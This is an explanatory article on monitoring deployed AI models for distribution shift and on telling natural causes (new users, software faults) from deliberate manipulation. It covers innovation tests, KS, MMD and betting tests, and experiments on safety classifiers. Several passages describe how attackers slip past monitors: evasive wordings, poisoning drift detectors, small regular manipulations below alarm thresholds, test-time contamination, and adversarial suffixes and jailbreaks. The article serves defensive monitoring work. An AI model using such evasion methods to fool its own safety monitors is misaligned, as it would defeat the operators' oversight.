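# Telling natural distribution shift from deliberate manipulation when monitoring deployed AI models

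## Why the cause of a shift matters, and what a monitor can see

Distribution shift is a change in the statistical make-up of the data a machine-learning model receives, compared with its reference data, a sample of past data that the model's operators have accepted as normal. Because models learn from past examples, a shift can make them less accurate. Operators therefore run monitors, programs that compare incoming data with the reference data and raise an alarm when the two differ too much. Some shifts are natural, meaning that nobody intended them as an attack. A change of season, a new group of users or a software fault can cause one. Other shifts come from manipulation, where someone alters or chooses inputs or data to mislead the model or its monitor. The alarm can look the same in either case. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tracing Distribution Shifts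 with Causal System Maps* that a shift indicates that something changed but not why.

Suppose a chatbot has a safety classifier in front of it, a small model that scores each incoming message from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be a request for dangerous help. Normally 4% of messages score above 0.5, but one morning the share drops to 2% and stays there. The company may have signed up several hundred schools the evening before, so that pupils' homework questions now dilute the rest of the traffic. An update to the software that prepares messages for the classifier may have started cutting them off after 200 characters, so the rest is never scored. Or people whose messages used to score high may have found a wording that scores low and shared it.

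The case is invented, but its list of causes is close to a real one. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) studies three ways these classifiers fail: distribution shift, targeted evasion, and invalid scores from monitoring models that are allowed too little text for their reasoning.

### Responses that conflict

If the schools are the cause, the operators should update the reference data and perhaps retrain the classifier on a sample that includes pupils. If the software is cutting messages short, they should repair it, because a classifier retrained on truncated messages would perform worse once the bug was fixed. If people have found an evasive wording, the operators will want to block those messages, but not everything unfamiliar, because that would also shut out the schools. They will also want to keep the evasive messages out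 of the training data until a person has checked them, since retraining on unchecked messages could teach the classifier that the attackers' wording is normal.

*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) describes both sides of this dilemma for models that learn continuously from a stream of data. An attacker who injects false data during a stable period can trigger the drift detector and make the model adapt to that data. A learner that treats all new data as corrupt avoids this, but it can no longer adapt to real changes. Injected data can also hinder the adaptation a model needs during a genuine shift. Labelling the injected examples can use up the budget for human labelling, even if the experts recognise every one as false.

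Correct labels do not fully protect a model against manipulation. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) examines malware classifiers that retrain on the files a drift detector ranks as most unusual. It considers an attacker who plants correctly labelled files among them.

Retraining can also work against deliberate attacks, so "retrain for natural shift, block for an attack" is too simple a rule. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected ten months of ordinary chatbot requests and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a chatbot past its safety training. They retrained a detector every week on its own verdicts, with no new human labels. With the detector set to flag only one benign request in a thousand, the share of jailbreaks it missed fell from 4% to 0.3%. This result depends on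 their stated assumption that attackers do not know about the detector, or at least do not shape their prompts to pass it. Without that assumption, weekly retraining on the detector's own verdicts would give attackers the kind of opening that Korycki and Krawczyk warn about.

A wrong guess about the cause can also lead to the wrong decision about whether to intervene. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to estimate a model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, without fresh labels. The model predicts which subscribers will leave a music streaming service. Importance weighting assumes that the population has changed, and gives more weight to past users who resemble the current ones. Optimal transport assumes that the records have changed but the outcomes behind them have not. When the researchers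 simulated a real fall in listening, importance weighting was off by 0.01 and optimal transport by 0.41. When they simulated a fault in matching users to their listening records, which set activity to zero for a random half of the rows, importance weighting was off by 0.16 and optimal transport by 0.05. Assuming that the score had not moved would have given errors of 0.12 in the first case and 0.09 in the second. In both cases, assuming the wrong cause gave a larger error than ignoring the shift, even though the experiment included only innocent causes and no attacker.

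### Harmful and deliberate are separate questions

Whether a shift makes the model worse is a separate question from whether somebody caused it on purpose. People often merge the two, which causes much confusion about monitoring.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a shift as harmful when it pushes Rₜ, the model's expected loss on data arriving at time t, too far above R₀, its expected loss on data like the reference data. Expected loss is the model's average error by whatever measure the operators use. This definition doesn't depend on who or what caused the shift, so natural and deliberate shifts can each be harmful or harmless.

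A natural shift can even improve a model's accuracy. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, tested shift detectors on fourteen datasets, using pretrained models that make predictions about tabular data. On one dataset, Adult Income, the shift raised the model's accuracy by 9.4 percentage points, yet twelve of the fifteen existing detection methods in the comparison raised an alarm on practically every shifted batch. The alarms correctly indicated that the data had changed, but an operator who read them as a sign of failure or attack would have been wrong.

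A failure at the internet company Cloudflare (2025) on 18 November 2025 shows that a natural shift can do great harm. Cloudflare runs a machine-learning model that scores every web request by how likely it is to come from a bot. The model depends on a file of input features that a database query rebuilds every five minutes. A change to the database's permissions made the query return duplicate rows, and the file more than doubled in size. The software crashed on the company's newer servers. On the older ones it kept running but gave all traffic a score of zero, so customers' rules for blocking bots would have turned away large numbers of legitimate visitors. The engineers first suspected an attack, for two reasons. Only part of the database had the new permissions, so good and bad files alternated and the network kept recovering and failing again, which is unusual for an internal error. The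 company's status page, which is hosted entirely outside its own network, also happened to go down at the same time. Core traffic took about three hours to recover.

Piet and colleagues found a deliberate and harmful shift in their data. They trained a detector on the first month of jailbreaks and never updated it. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later, as people moved on to new prompts.

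The remaining combination, deliberate but harmless, is the easiest to overlook. Many jailbreak attempts do no harm because the chatbot refuses, and Piet and colleagues leave their detector free to class such attempts either way. Yet failed attempts may be worth an operator's attention, because attackers learn from them. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) describes attackers who first submit probes, inputs meant only to reveal how the classifier responds, and then use the results to craft the inputs that do the damage. The paper counts a change as adversarial drift only if it lowers the model's performance. That definition suits the paper's goal of restoring a classifier after an attack, but it excludes the harmless probing stage, which a monitor that tracks only accuracy would also miss.

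Research has largely treated natural shift and deliberate manipulation separately. Nguyen and colleagues designed their detector to find harm, and they exclude adversarial inputs and engineering errors from its scope. The guide to machine learning attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, leaves out failures that involve no adversary. An operator with an unexplained alarm cannot yet know which literature applies.

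### Kinds of shift and kinds of manipulation

Statisticians sort shifts by which part of the data changes. Write X for the input and Y for its label, the correct answer. The usual kinds, which much of the literature calls "drift", are these:

- *Covariate shift*: the inputs, P(X), change, but the right answer for any given input, P(Y | X), does not. Pupils join the chatbot and ask about fractions.
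- *Label shift*: the proportions of the answers, P(Y), change, while the inputs within each class look as they did before. Fraud rises from 1% to 3% of card payments in December, by the same old tricks.
- *Concept shift*: the right answer for a given input, P(Y | X), changes. A sign-in from abroad is suspicious until the firm opens a foreign office.

None of these names identifies the cause of a shift. A fraud ring that doubles its activity produces label shift, and so does a bad economic year. A fault can also appear on the dashboard as concept shift. Leest and colleagues simulated a broken matching step that recorded zero activity for users who still listened every day. Such users leave less often than truly inactive ones, so the recorded link between activity and leaving changed even though nobody's behaviour had.

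An adversarial input is one that an attacker has modified so that it stays similar to the original but makes a deployed model give the output the attacker wants. Security researchers call the use of such inputs evasion. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or alters part of the data from which the model learns. These definitions are essentially NIST's. An attacker can also target the monitor, because operators who keep refreshing its reference data may take in the attacker's data.

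The false-alarm rate is the share of unaffected cases in which the monitor raises an alarm. A monitor that tests one batch of data every hour at a rate of 5% will raise slightly more than one false alarm a day on average, and a filter that wrongly stops only 0.1% of ordinary messages will stop a thousand in every million. "Unaffected" means different things for different monitors, so a vendor's figure for one kind of false alarm can't be used for another. For a test of distribution shift, it means that the data have not changed. For a monitor of harm, it means that the model has not become worse, and for a monitor of manipulation, it means that no attacker is at work. On the Adult Income data, the older detectors correctly detected a change in the data, but the model had not become worse and no attacker was at work.

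### What a monitor records

A monitor of a deployed model usually has access to the model's inputs, or features computed from them, and to its outputs, including confidence scores. If the operators run the model themselves, the monitor may also have access to the internal representations, which are the lists of numbers the model computes between input and output. Most shift detectors use one of these three kinds of data.

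The labels would show harm directly, but they come late or never. In examples from Leest and colleagues, a bank may learn of a fraud only from a later chargeback, a subscription service notices that a customer has left only after a period of inactivity, and a lender waits months to find out whether a borrower defaults. Monitors therefore rely on the unlabelled data. As a result, according to *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), traditional shift detection methods cannot tell harmful shifts from benign ones.

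None of these records include intent. Labels come closest, since "fraud" describes what somebody meant to do. But a thief who uses a stolen card without thinking about the bank's model gets the same label as one who splits up purchases because the model gives small payments low scores. Only the second thief has manipulated the model. Chatbot usage logs have the same limit. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which draws on three workshops and 87 papers, lists limited understanding of users' intent among the gaps in current practice. Its example is Clio, Anthropic's tool for analysing usage, which cannot definitively determine what a user intended by a request.

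Anyone who wants to know the cause must therefore infer it, and an observation helps only if it is more probable under one cause than under another. The chatbot's operators might well find such observations. Pupils would arrive on new accounts during school hours. An evasive wording might recur in nearly the same form. A fault that truncates messages would cut every long message to exactly two hundred characters, whoever sent it.

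An attacker can manipulate some of these clues more easily than others. Someone who expects the operators to look can open new accounts, write during school hours and vary the wording, but would find it much harder to shorten every other user's messages. Korycki and Krawczyk suggest that attacks may come periodically and usually make up only a small part of the incoming data, whereas real change becomes more prevalent as the stream continues. That may be true of many attacks, but a patient attacker could imitate the slow growth of a real change. Each monitoring method must therefore be judged on which observations would differ between new users, a fault and an attack, and whether the attacker can remove the difference.

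## Innovation tests: watching the errors of a one-step prediction

Readings from aircraft, chemical plants and power grids change all the time for ordinary reasons, so comparing each one with a fixed sample of normal readings would set off false alarms all day. Engineers instead model how the system behaves and watch the residual, the difference between the actual reading and the one calculated from the model. In a power grid, the model may relate readings from many meters at a single moment. When the model predicts the next reading from earlier ones, engineers call the residual an innovation, because it is the part of the new reading that past readings did not predict.

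The standard source of innovations is the Kalman filter, an algorithm that estimates a hidden, changing quantity from noisy readings.

### The Kalman filter

Suppose the operators of a chatbot track the average length of their users' messages, in words. The true average is the state, the hidden quantity they want to know. Assume it follows a random walk, changing each day by a random amount with mean 0 and process variance Q = 1. The operators measure only a small sample of messages, and the sample's average, y, differs from the true one by a random error with measurement variance R = 2. Each day the filter goes through four steps.

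1. It predicts today's average. A random walk is as likely to rise as to fall, so the prediction, x̂⁻, is simply yesterday's estimate. If yesterday's estimate had an error variance of P, the prediction has an error variance of P⁻ = P + Q, because the true average has moved overnight.
2. It takes in today's observation, y.
3. It subtracts the prediction from the observation, which gives the innovation, e = y − x̂⁻. The innovation has variance S = P⁻ + R, since both the prediction and the sample can be off.
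4. It corrects the estimate by a fraction of the innovation: x̂ = x̂⁻ + Ke. The fraction K = P⁻/S is the gain. The error variance falls to P = (1 − K)P⁻, and the next day starts from there.

The filter mostly keeps its prediction when the samples are very noisy, because the gain K is then small, and mostly follows the sample when the true average moves a lot from day to day, which brings K close to 1.

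In this example the variances settle quickly. With P⁻ = 2, the innovation variance is 4, the gain is 0.5 and P is 1, so the next day's P⁻ is 1 + 1 = 2 again. If the prediction variance starts at 11, it falls to 2.04 after three readings. Once the variances have settled, a prediction of 40 words and a sample average of 45 give an innovation of 5 and a new estimate of 42.5. Real systems have many hidden quantities and sensors, so engineers use matrices instead of single numbers, but the steps are the same.

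*A View of Three Decades of Linear Filtering Theory* (Kailath, 1974) traces the idea to Norbert Wiener, who worked out in 1942 how to predict noisy signals while working on how to aim anti-aircraft guns. Wiener's solution was hard to update as new data came in, which became a problem in the late 1950s, when every pass of a satellite over a tracking station brought more readings. Rudolf Kalman's filter of 1960 needed only the latest estimate and the latest reading, and groups at NASA and MIT soon turned it into programs for space missions. From 1968, Kailath's own work made the innovations, or one-step prediction errors, the starting point for the whole theory. In 1971 Mehra and Peschon proposed finding faults by testing whether the innovations still behaved as they should. By 1975, when *A survey of design methods for failure detection in dynamic systems* appeared, such tests were one of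 the established approaches.

### What the innovations should look like

When the model is right, the innovations average zero. If they didn't, the predictions would be consistently too high or too low, and the filter could do better by shifting them. Their variance is S, which follows from Q and R before any reading arrives. They are also white, meaning uncorrelated over time. If a high innovation today made a high one more likely tomorrow, the prediction would have left out information in the past readings.

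Fioravanti, Mazzá and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Detection of Anomalous Events in Submarine Cables Using Distributed Deformation Sensing*, list the assumptions behind their model of a cable on the seabed: no outside force pushes on the cable persistently, its physical properties stay roughly constant, and the disturbances from waves and currents average out to zero. They describe these assumptions as idealisations that are realistic over short periods. If the innovations depart from their expected pattern, at least one assumption has failed, and the operators still have to find out which.

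### Tests of size

The simplest test divides the squared innovation by its variance:

z = e²/S

If the noise follows a bell curve, z follows the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. On ordinary days, z averages 1, exceeding 3.84 on 5% of them and 6.63 on 1%. An innovation of 5 words scores 25/4 = 6.25, which triggers an alarm if operators accept a 5% false-alarm rate but not if they accept only 1%. For m sensors, the score becomes z = eᵀS⁻¹e, with an average of m.

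The score depends on how much movement the operators allow for. If they had set the process variance at 4 instead of 1, the innovation variance would be about 7.5, and the same 5 words would score 3.3, too low to raise an alarm at either level. Fioravanti and colleagues describe the same trade-off for their cable, where assuming more process noise suppresses false alarms but makes the detector less sensitive to minor tampering.

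Because this test evaluates one reading at a time, it detects large, sudden changes well but often misses small, persistent ones. Suppose messages start growing by 0.75 words a day. The filter adjusts its estimate by only half of each innovation, so it lags behind, and the innovations settle at an average of 1.5. That raises the average score only from 1 to 1.56, well within the daily noise.

Averaging over a window of days helps, but how much depends on which quantity the operators average. *Real-time Estimator of Actuator Control and Health (REACH)* (2026), a monitoring method for an eel-like soft robot, averages z over the last N readings and sets upper and lower limits on the result. An average above the upper limit indicates that the filter is biased, and one below the lower limit indicates that its variances are set larger than the errors justify. For ten readings from one sensor, limits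 at the 5% level would be about 0.32 and 2.05. The average of 1.56 lies between them, so the slow lengthening of messages would usually go undetected.

Fioravanti and colleagues average the innovations first and square afterwards. For a single sensor, their statistic over M readings is

T = M ē²/S

where ē is the average innovation. Ten days with an average innovation of 1.5 give T = 10 × 2.25/4 = 5.6, which is above 3.84 and raises an alarm. Random errors of opposite sign cancel in ē, while a steady drift does not. The price is that this statistic is poor at catching a change that makes the innovations larger in both directions. For that, the average of z is the better choice.

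The average score over a window can also mislead if the filter discards outliers. Many filters do, and *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) warns that the usual reading of the average is then no longer valid. Suppose the monitor averages only the scores below 3.84. On ordinary data, the average drops from 1 to 0.76, so a sound filter looks overcautious. If the innovation variance then doubles from 4 to 8, the average of the remaining scores is 0.99, close to the 1 expected from a sound filter when no scores are discarded. The share of discarded readings would reveal the change, since it rises from 5% to 17%.

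A window also needs a length, and nobody knows in advance how long a change will last. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, avoids the choice by keeping a running total:

Cₖ = max(0, Cₖ₋₁ + zₖ − a)

Each day the monitor adds the new score to a running total and subtracts a fixed allowance, a. The total never goes below zero, and when it passes a threshold τ, the monitor raises an alarm and resets it to zero. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, explain how to set a and τ. The allowance has to be larger than the normal average score, or the total will climb past any threshold even without a fault. Operators then choose the threshold that gives the false-alarm rate they will accept. With an allowance of 1.2, the total in the messages example falls by an average of 0.2 a day in normal operation, when the floor at zero doesn't limit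 it. Under the slow lengthening it rises by an average of 0.36 a day, so evidence too weak to detect in a single reading builds up.

A more powerful version of CUSUM adds up how much more probable each score is under a fault than under normal operation. To use it, the operators must know what the scores look like under a fault. Murguia and Ruths decide against using it to detect attacks because an attacker can produce any sequence of scores, and a monitor that assumes one kind of sequence may miss the others.

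### Tests of order

All the tests so far would give nearly the same result if somebody shuffled the days within a window (CUSUM is a partial exception). Whiteness tests look at the order. The most common one computes the correlation between each innovation and the one before:

r = Σ eₖeₖ₋₁ / Σ eₖ²

For N white innovations, r should stay within about ±1.96/√N in 95% of cases.

The correlation between successive innovations can reveal something about the cause of a change that their size cannot. Suppose the users become more changeable, so that the process variance rises from 1 to 4 while the filter keeps its old gain of 0.5. The innovation variance doubles to 8. It also doubles to 8 if the operators' samples get worse instead and the measurement variance rises from 2 to 5, so the chi-squared scores look the same. But the correlation is +0.25 with the more changeable users, because the filter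 adjusts too slowly and its errors tend to repeat in the same direction. With the worse samples it is −0.125, because the filter adjusts to sampling errors and then has to correct itself. It takes about 60 readings for the 95% band to narrow to ±0.25, and about 250 for ±0.125. The correlation distinguishes changeable users from noisy samples, but not accident from manipulation, since someone who deliberately adds random errors to the samples produces the same −0.125 as a careless sampling program.

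Innovations can also fail a whiteness test for harmless reasons. *An Adaptive Kalman Filter that Learns the Coloring Dynamics* (2026) proves, for linear systems with white and independent measurement noise, that the innovations are white exactly when the process noise is white. Many ordinary disturbances, such as a gust of wind or an exam season, last for several readings and so are not white. The paper's filter learns the pattern of such disturbances until the innovations are white again. This is useful when the pattern is natural, but the filter would presumably also learn a regular pattern that an attacker had introduced.

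*Extended Kalman Filter-Based State Estimation for a Nine-Compartment Nonlinear Epidemic Model* (2026) describes a filter that fails a whiteness test but still gives accurate estimates. The filter tracks a simulated epidemic modelled on Italy's third wave of COVID-19. Its innovations for vaccinations clearly fail the test because the model interpolates between daily figures.

Tests of signs need fewer assumptions about the noise. Ordinary innovations are positive about half the time, so the probability that seven in a row have the same sign is 1 in 64. In *Detection of Hidden Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, Bonczek and Bezzo (2021) instead count how often the chi-squared score switches between rising and falling. Among three independent scores, the second is the highest or the lowest in four of the six possible orders, so the direction should switch two times out of three. Their earlier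 detectors tested the residuals with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares the sizes of positive and negative values, and the runs test, which counts unbroken stretches.

These tests matter because a manipulation can be small but too regular. Someone who controls the sampled figure and knows the filter could make every innovation exactly +1. Each score would be 0.25, far below any alarm threshold, and the CUSUM total would stay at zero while the estimate rose by half a word every day. The run of positive signs becomes suspicious within a week. After ten days the average score is below the lower limit of 0.32, because the innovations are smaller than expected. The windowed-mean statistic exceeds 3.84 on the sixteenth day. An attacker who also knew of these tests could vary the signs and sizes to pass them, but the estimate would then move more slowly.

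### A biased sensor and a real jump

An update to the logging program could make it count five words too many in every message. Alternatively, the program could be working correctly while new users raise the true average message length by five words. How would the filter respond in each case?

In both cases the samples rise by five words and stay there. The innovation averages 5 on the first day. The filter corrects its estimate by half of that, which brings the next day's prediction 2.5 words closer to the new readings, so the average innovation falls to 2.5 on the second day and 1.25 on the third. For a change of any size b, the average innovations are b, b/2, b/4 and so on, and the chance of an alarm falls as they shrink.

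| Day | Average innovation | Chance of an alarm at the 5% level | Average error of the estimate if the count is wrong | Average error of the estimate if the users have changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 71% | +2.5 | −2.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 24% | +3.8 | −1.3 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 10% | +4.4 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 6% | +4.7 | −0.3 |

The chi-squared test detects both changes fairly well but cannot tell them apart. No other test of the same series could either, because in this model the two mornings produce identical readings. The filter soon reaches the right answer if the users have changed, but if the count is wrong, it settles on a wrong answer, and by the fourth day its innovations look almost normal again. An operator who takes the lack of further alarms as a sign of recovery would therefore be right only if the users had changed.

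The exact match depends on the random walk, in which the effect of a jump persists. If the average length tended to return to a usual level, a real jump would gradually disappear from the readings, but a counting error would not. A model with more structure can therefore separate some causes, but only if they affect the readings differently. It still couldn't distinguish a bug that adds five words from someone editing the log to add five words.

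Engineering researchers mostly accept this limit. Murguia and Ruths use a single term in their equations for whatever a fault or an attacker adds to a sensor reading, and they describe attacks as "induced faults". Fioravanti and colleagues simulated a kilometre of cable with ten measuring points and applied a force to its middle for five seconds. They used an alarm threshold of 25, which ordinary noise exceeds in about 0.5% of tests. The test statistic rose clearly above it while the force lasted, then peaked again afterwards because the cable was still swinging. They say the force represents either an anchor strike or deliberate tampering. They leave classifying disturbances to future work and have not yet tried the method on a real cable.

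### Innovations in machine learning

There are no known equations of motion for chatbot users, so a monitor of an AI model usually has to learn its predictor from past data. Any forecast can serve as a starting point. For example, the operators could train a model to predict tomorrow's share of high-scoring messages from the weekday, the school calendar and the past month, and treat the forecast error as the innovation. This already improves on comparing against a fixed set of reference data, because a drop that comes every Saturday would cause no alarm.

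A language model makes one-step predictions of text. It assigns a probability p to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the surprise at the token that arrives is −log₂ p, in bits. Surprise has to be adjusted to make it an innovation, because its average is not zero. For example, if the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the surprise will be 0.15 or 3.32 bits, and 0.47 on average. A monitor can compute this expected surprise before the token arrives, then subtract it from the actual surprise. If the model's probabilities are right, the remainder averages zero whatever the earlier tokens were, and it is uncorrelated from token to token. Its variance still changes at every step, so a chi-squared score would have to use a new variance each time.

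The condition that the probabilities are right is hard to meet, because they would have to match how this chatbot's users write. Further training a model to give good answers does little to keep it accurate about that. A language model also adjusts to recent text, so a strange phrase is less surprising the second time, much as the filter's innovations shrink after a jump.

Wang and Tong (2021), in *Innovations Autoencoder and its Application in One-class Anomalous Sequence Detection*, try to learn the innovations from data. They use a stricter definition than the Kalman filter needs. Each innovation must be statistically independent of the entire past, not just uncorrelated with it, and all must follow the same distribution, here a uniform one between −1 and 1. The original data must also be recoverable from them. In the simplest case, where each value is α times the last one plus fresh noise,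 subtracting α times the last value gives the innovation. For harder cases, they train one neural network, the encoder, to turn data into innovations and another, the decoder, to turn them back. A third network compares the encoder's output with uniform noise, and training makes their distributions more alike while keeping the decoder's errors small.

If the data are normal, the innovations should be indistinguishable from uniform noise. To check this, the monitor sorts them into many equal bins and counts how many bins are empty, hold one value, hold two, and so on.

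Wang and Tong compared this with ordinary predictors on voltage recordings from two real power systems. Independent errors should pass a test that counts unbroken rises and falls. The errors of a linear predictor and a neural-network predictor failed it on both systems, with p-values below 0.0001. The learned innovations passed, with p-values of 0.999 and 0.876. On one of the systems, the researchers had used a large battery to feed in abnormal power. Their detector ranked an abnormal stretch above a normal one 84% of the time, while three other machine-learning methods did no better than chance (50%). In a synthetic test, they changed only the shape of the noise and kept the correlations the same. Their detector scored 96% on this test, while a classical test of correlation scored 50%.

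These are good results on well-behaved signals, but the innovations from a learned predictor lack much of what made the Kalman filter's easy to interpret. Their variance no longer follows from the model, so operators have to set thresholds on reference data, and the thresholds depend on the quality of that data. The innovations are also no longer guaranteed to be independent, as the failed predictors show. Wang and Tong prove that the output of their networks approaches the true innovations as the networks grow, but the proof assumes unlimited training data and training that finds the best possible solution. It also covers only blocks of a fixed length, so dependence over longer periods can remain.

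The proof also assumes that a true innovations sequence exists, which it may not. According to *Novelty Detection in Time Series via Weak Innovations Representation* (2022), Murray Rosenblatt found cases without one in 1959, including a process that switches between two states with fixed probabilities. Tong and Wang acknowledge in *AI Foundation Model for Time Series with Innovations Representation* (2025) that general conditions for existence are still an open problem. Their newer model, a transformer for engineering data, can also use what they call weak innovations, which only require the decoder to produce data with the same statistics as the original, not to recover the original itself. Weak innovations exist for more processes and seem easier to learn, but they can lose information that a decision needs.

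Of these losses, losing the ability to recover the data probably matters most for detecting manipulation. Anyone who has a Kalman filter's starting estimate and innovations can reconstruct the readings exactly, whatever they were. Two different series therefore never give the same innovations, and any change in the statistics of the readings changes the statistics of the innovations somehow, even if a particular test misses it. A learned encoder is trained only on normal data, so Wang and Tong have to assume that abnormal data will not come out looking like uniform noise, which they call "reasonable in practice". The assumption is probably reasonable for a battery that feeds in power at the wrong time, but less so for an attacker who can keep trying inputs until the encoder's output looks normal. Wang and Tong also point to many examples of unusual inputs that standard detectors miss, and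 they cite an argument by Lan and Dinh that even a perfect model of the normal data's probabilities cannot guarantee reliable detection.

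## Shift tests on deployed models: what an alarm establishes

Most monitors of deployed AI models use a two-sample test, which checks whether recent data and reference data differ by more than chance would explain. The test is easy to set up because it doesn't need a model to predict how users behave from day to day. But an alarm by itself shows only that the two sets of data probably came from different distributions. Any further conclusion depends on which data the monitor compares and how it sets the threshold.

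### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on scores

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test works on single numbers, such as the scores of the chatbot's safety classifier. For any value x, let F_ref(x) be the share of reference scores at or below x, and F_w(x) the same share among the w most recent scores. The statistic is the largest gap between the two:

D = max over x of |F_w(x) − F_ref(x)|

In the chatbot example, 96% of scores normally lie at or below 0.5, and after the change 98% do. If the gap is no larger anywhere else, D is about 0.02. Two samples of 100 messages differ by far more than that by chance, so the standard 5% threshold is about 0.19. Each sample would need more than 9,000 messages to bring the threshold down to 0.02. The share of messages scoring above 0.5 has halved, but the KS statistic is small because those messages were only 4% of the total before the change.

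The standard threshold is also valid only if the operators test once. The chance of at least one false alarm grows with every further test, though more slowly if the windows overlap. Leong accounts for this by simulation, running 50 streams of unshifted prompts through the monitor, recording the largest D in each, and setting the threshold at the 97th percentile of those maxima. This threshold allows for every test in a stream as long as the simulated ones, but not in a longer stream. It is also imprecise, because the 97th percentile of 50 values depends almost entirely on the two largest.

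### Maximum mean discrepancy on internal representations

A homework question and an office email may both score 0.01, so a KS test on scores can miss the arrival of the schools altogether. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can compare the classifier's internal representations instead, which hold between 768 and 4,096 numbers per message in the classifiers Leong tested. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) defines MMD as the largest difference between the two distributions in the average of any function from a fixed class. Nobody has to search through the functions, because the answer follows from how similar the data points are to each other. A common measure of similarity is k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical points and close to 0 for distant ones. Then

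MMD² = (average similarity within the reference data) + (average similarity within the window) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. Suppose the pupils' questions have an average similarity of 0.6 to each other, the older messages have 0.5 to each other, and the average similarity between the two groups is 0.4. MMD² is then 0.6 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.3. Leong sets the threshold by randomly regrouping the reference data 1,000 times and taking the MMD² value that only 5% of the regroupings exceed.

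MMD detected the change in all 120 of Leong's test streams, as soon as it had a full window of shifted messages. Its false-alarm rate ranged from 0% to 10% across classifiers, measured on only 30 windows per classifier. This sensitivity is little help in finding the cause, because ordinary MMD responds to a new school subject as readily as to a new attack. Some researchers tune its similarity measure to adversarial inputs.

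A missing alarm is weak evidence too, because tests differ so much in what they detect. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and tested them on another. One model's accuracy fell from 98% to 84%, so the shift was harmful. With windows of just 16 images, the Cramér–von Mises test, a relative of KS that adds up the gaps at all points, detected shift at a consistently high rate, while a test based on Hellinger distance detected it at a low rate. Larger windows generally helped, but how much depended on the model and the data.

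### Betting that the data have changed

A monitor that runs for years needs a limit on false alarms that covers its whole life. Sequential tests by betting can provide one.

For each new observation, the monitor computes a score for how unusual it is. The conformal p-value, p, is the share of all scores so far, including the new one, that are at least as high. Assume that the data are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the observations is equally probable. Then p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the earlier p-values were (the monitor breaks ties at random). An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the p-values will not behave like this. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, multiply the gambler's wealth after each observation by

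h(p) = 1 + ε(p − 0.5)

The gambler must choose ε, which can be −1, 0 or 1, before seeing p. With ε = −1, a p-value of 0.1 multiplies the wealth by 1.4 and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If the data are exchangeable, the multiplier averages 1, so no strategy has an expected profit. The wealth is then a martingale, meaning that its expected next value is its present value. Ville's inequality states that the probability of a martingale like this ever reaching c times its starting value is at most 1/c. Operators who raise the alarm when the wealth reaches 100 times its starting value therefore have at most a 1% chance of ever getting a false alarm, however often they check. If a shift pushed every p-value down to 0.1 and the gambler kept ε at −1, the wealth would pass that threshold after 14 observations.

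In the classical version, the monitor adds each new score to the pool it ranks later scores against. After a shift, the pool fills with shifted data, which soon look ordinary. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) describes this effect, known as test-time contamination. This would help an attacker who introduces a manipulation slowly.

Operators can avoid contamination by keeping the reference data fixed, but then the p-values are no longer independent. If the reference sample happens to contain too few high scores, every later high score will look unusual. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) restores the guarantee by calculating how probable each rank is, given the earlier ranks, and having the gambler bet at odds set by those probabilities. For example, 500 reference scores divide the scale into 501 gaps. If nothing has changed,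 the first new score is equally likely to fall into any gap. The second is twice as likely to fall into the gap that holds the first as into any other gap (2/502 against 1/502).

Even when a test's guarantee is sound, an alarm indicates only that the data are not exchangeable, which can have causes other than distribution shift. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) points out that when a monitor watches a forecasting model, its scores can inherit correlations from the forecast errors. Chatbot messages from the same conversation also resemble each other. Leong suggests drawing messages from separate sessions and treating an alarm as a reason to investigate, never as a trigger for automatic blocking.

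### The tests on safety classifiers

Leong's main experiment used the KS test on four safety classifiers. Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 shifted ones of a single kind:

- paraphrases of harmful prompts
- harmful prompts in Singlish, an English-based creole of Singapore
- long harmless texts with a harmful passage inside
- jailbreaks from public collections
- harmful prompts with an adversarial suffix, a string of characters that a program has optimised to lower the classifier's score

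With 20 random seeds and two window sizes, this made 800 test runs. A run counted as a "control-validated" detection if the alarm came after the shift began and a parallel stream without a shift stayed quiet. This happened in 86.8% of runs, with a mean delay of 39.7 messages for windows of 100. The monitor never missed a shift outright. The other 106 runs failed because it raised an alarm too early or on the parallel stream.

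Leong stresses that the shifted data were mostly harmful prompts and the reference data were harmless, so the experiment measures how well the monitor detects a constructed change in the scores, not whether the classifier has become less accurate. Even a perfect classifier would set off the alarm at once, because it would score the harmful prompts high. The monitor also had a control-validated detection in 143 of 160 runs on the long texts, although two-thirds of these examples reached the classifier without their harmful passage because the software cut every text after 1,000 characters.

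The speed of an alarm does not indicate its cause either. For Llama Guard, one of the two larger classifiers, detecting paraphrases took an average of 70 messages and detecting adversarial suffixes took 28. For DeBERTa, a much smaller classifier, paraphrases took 28 and suffixes took 37.

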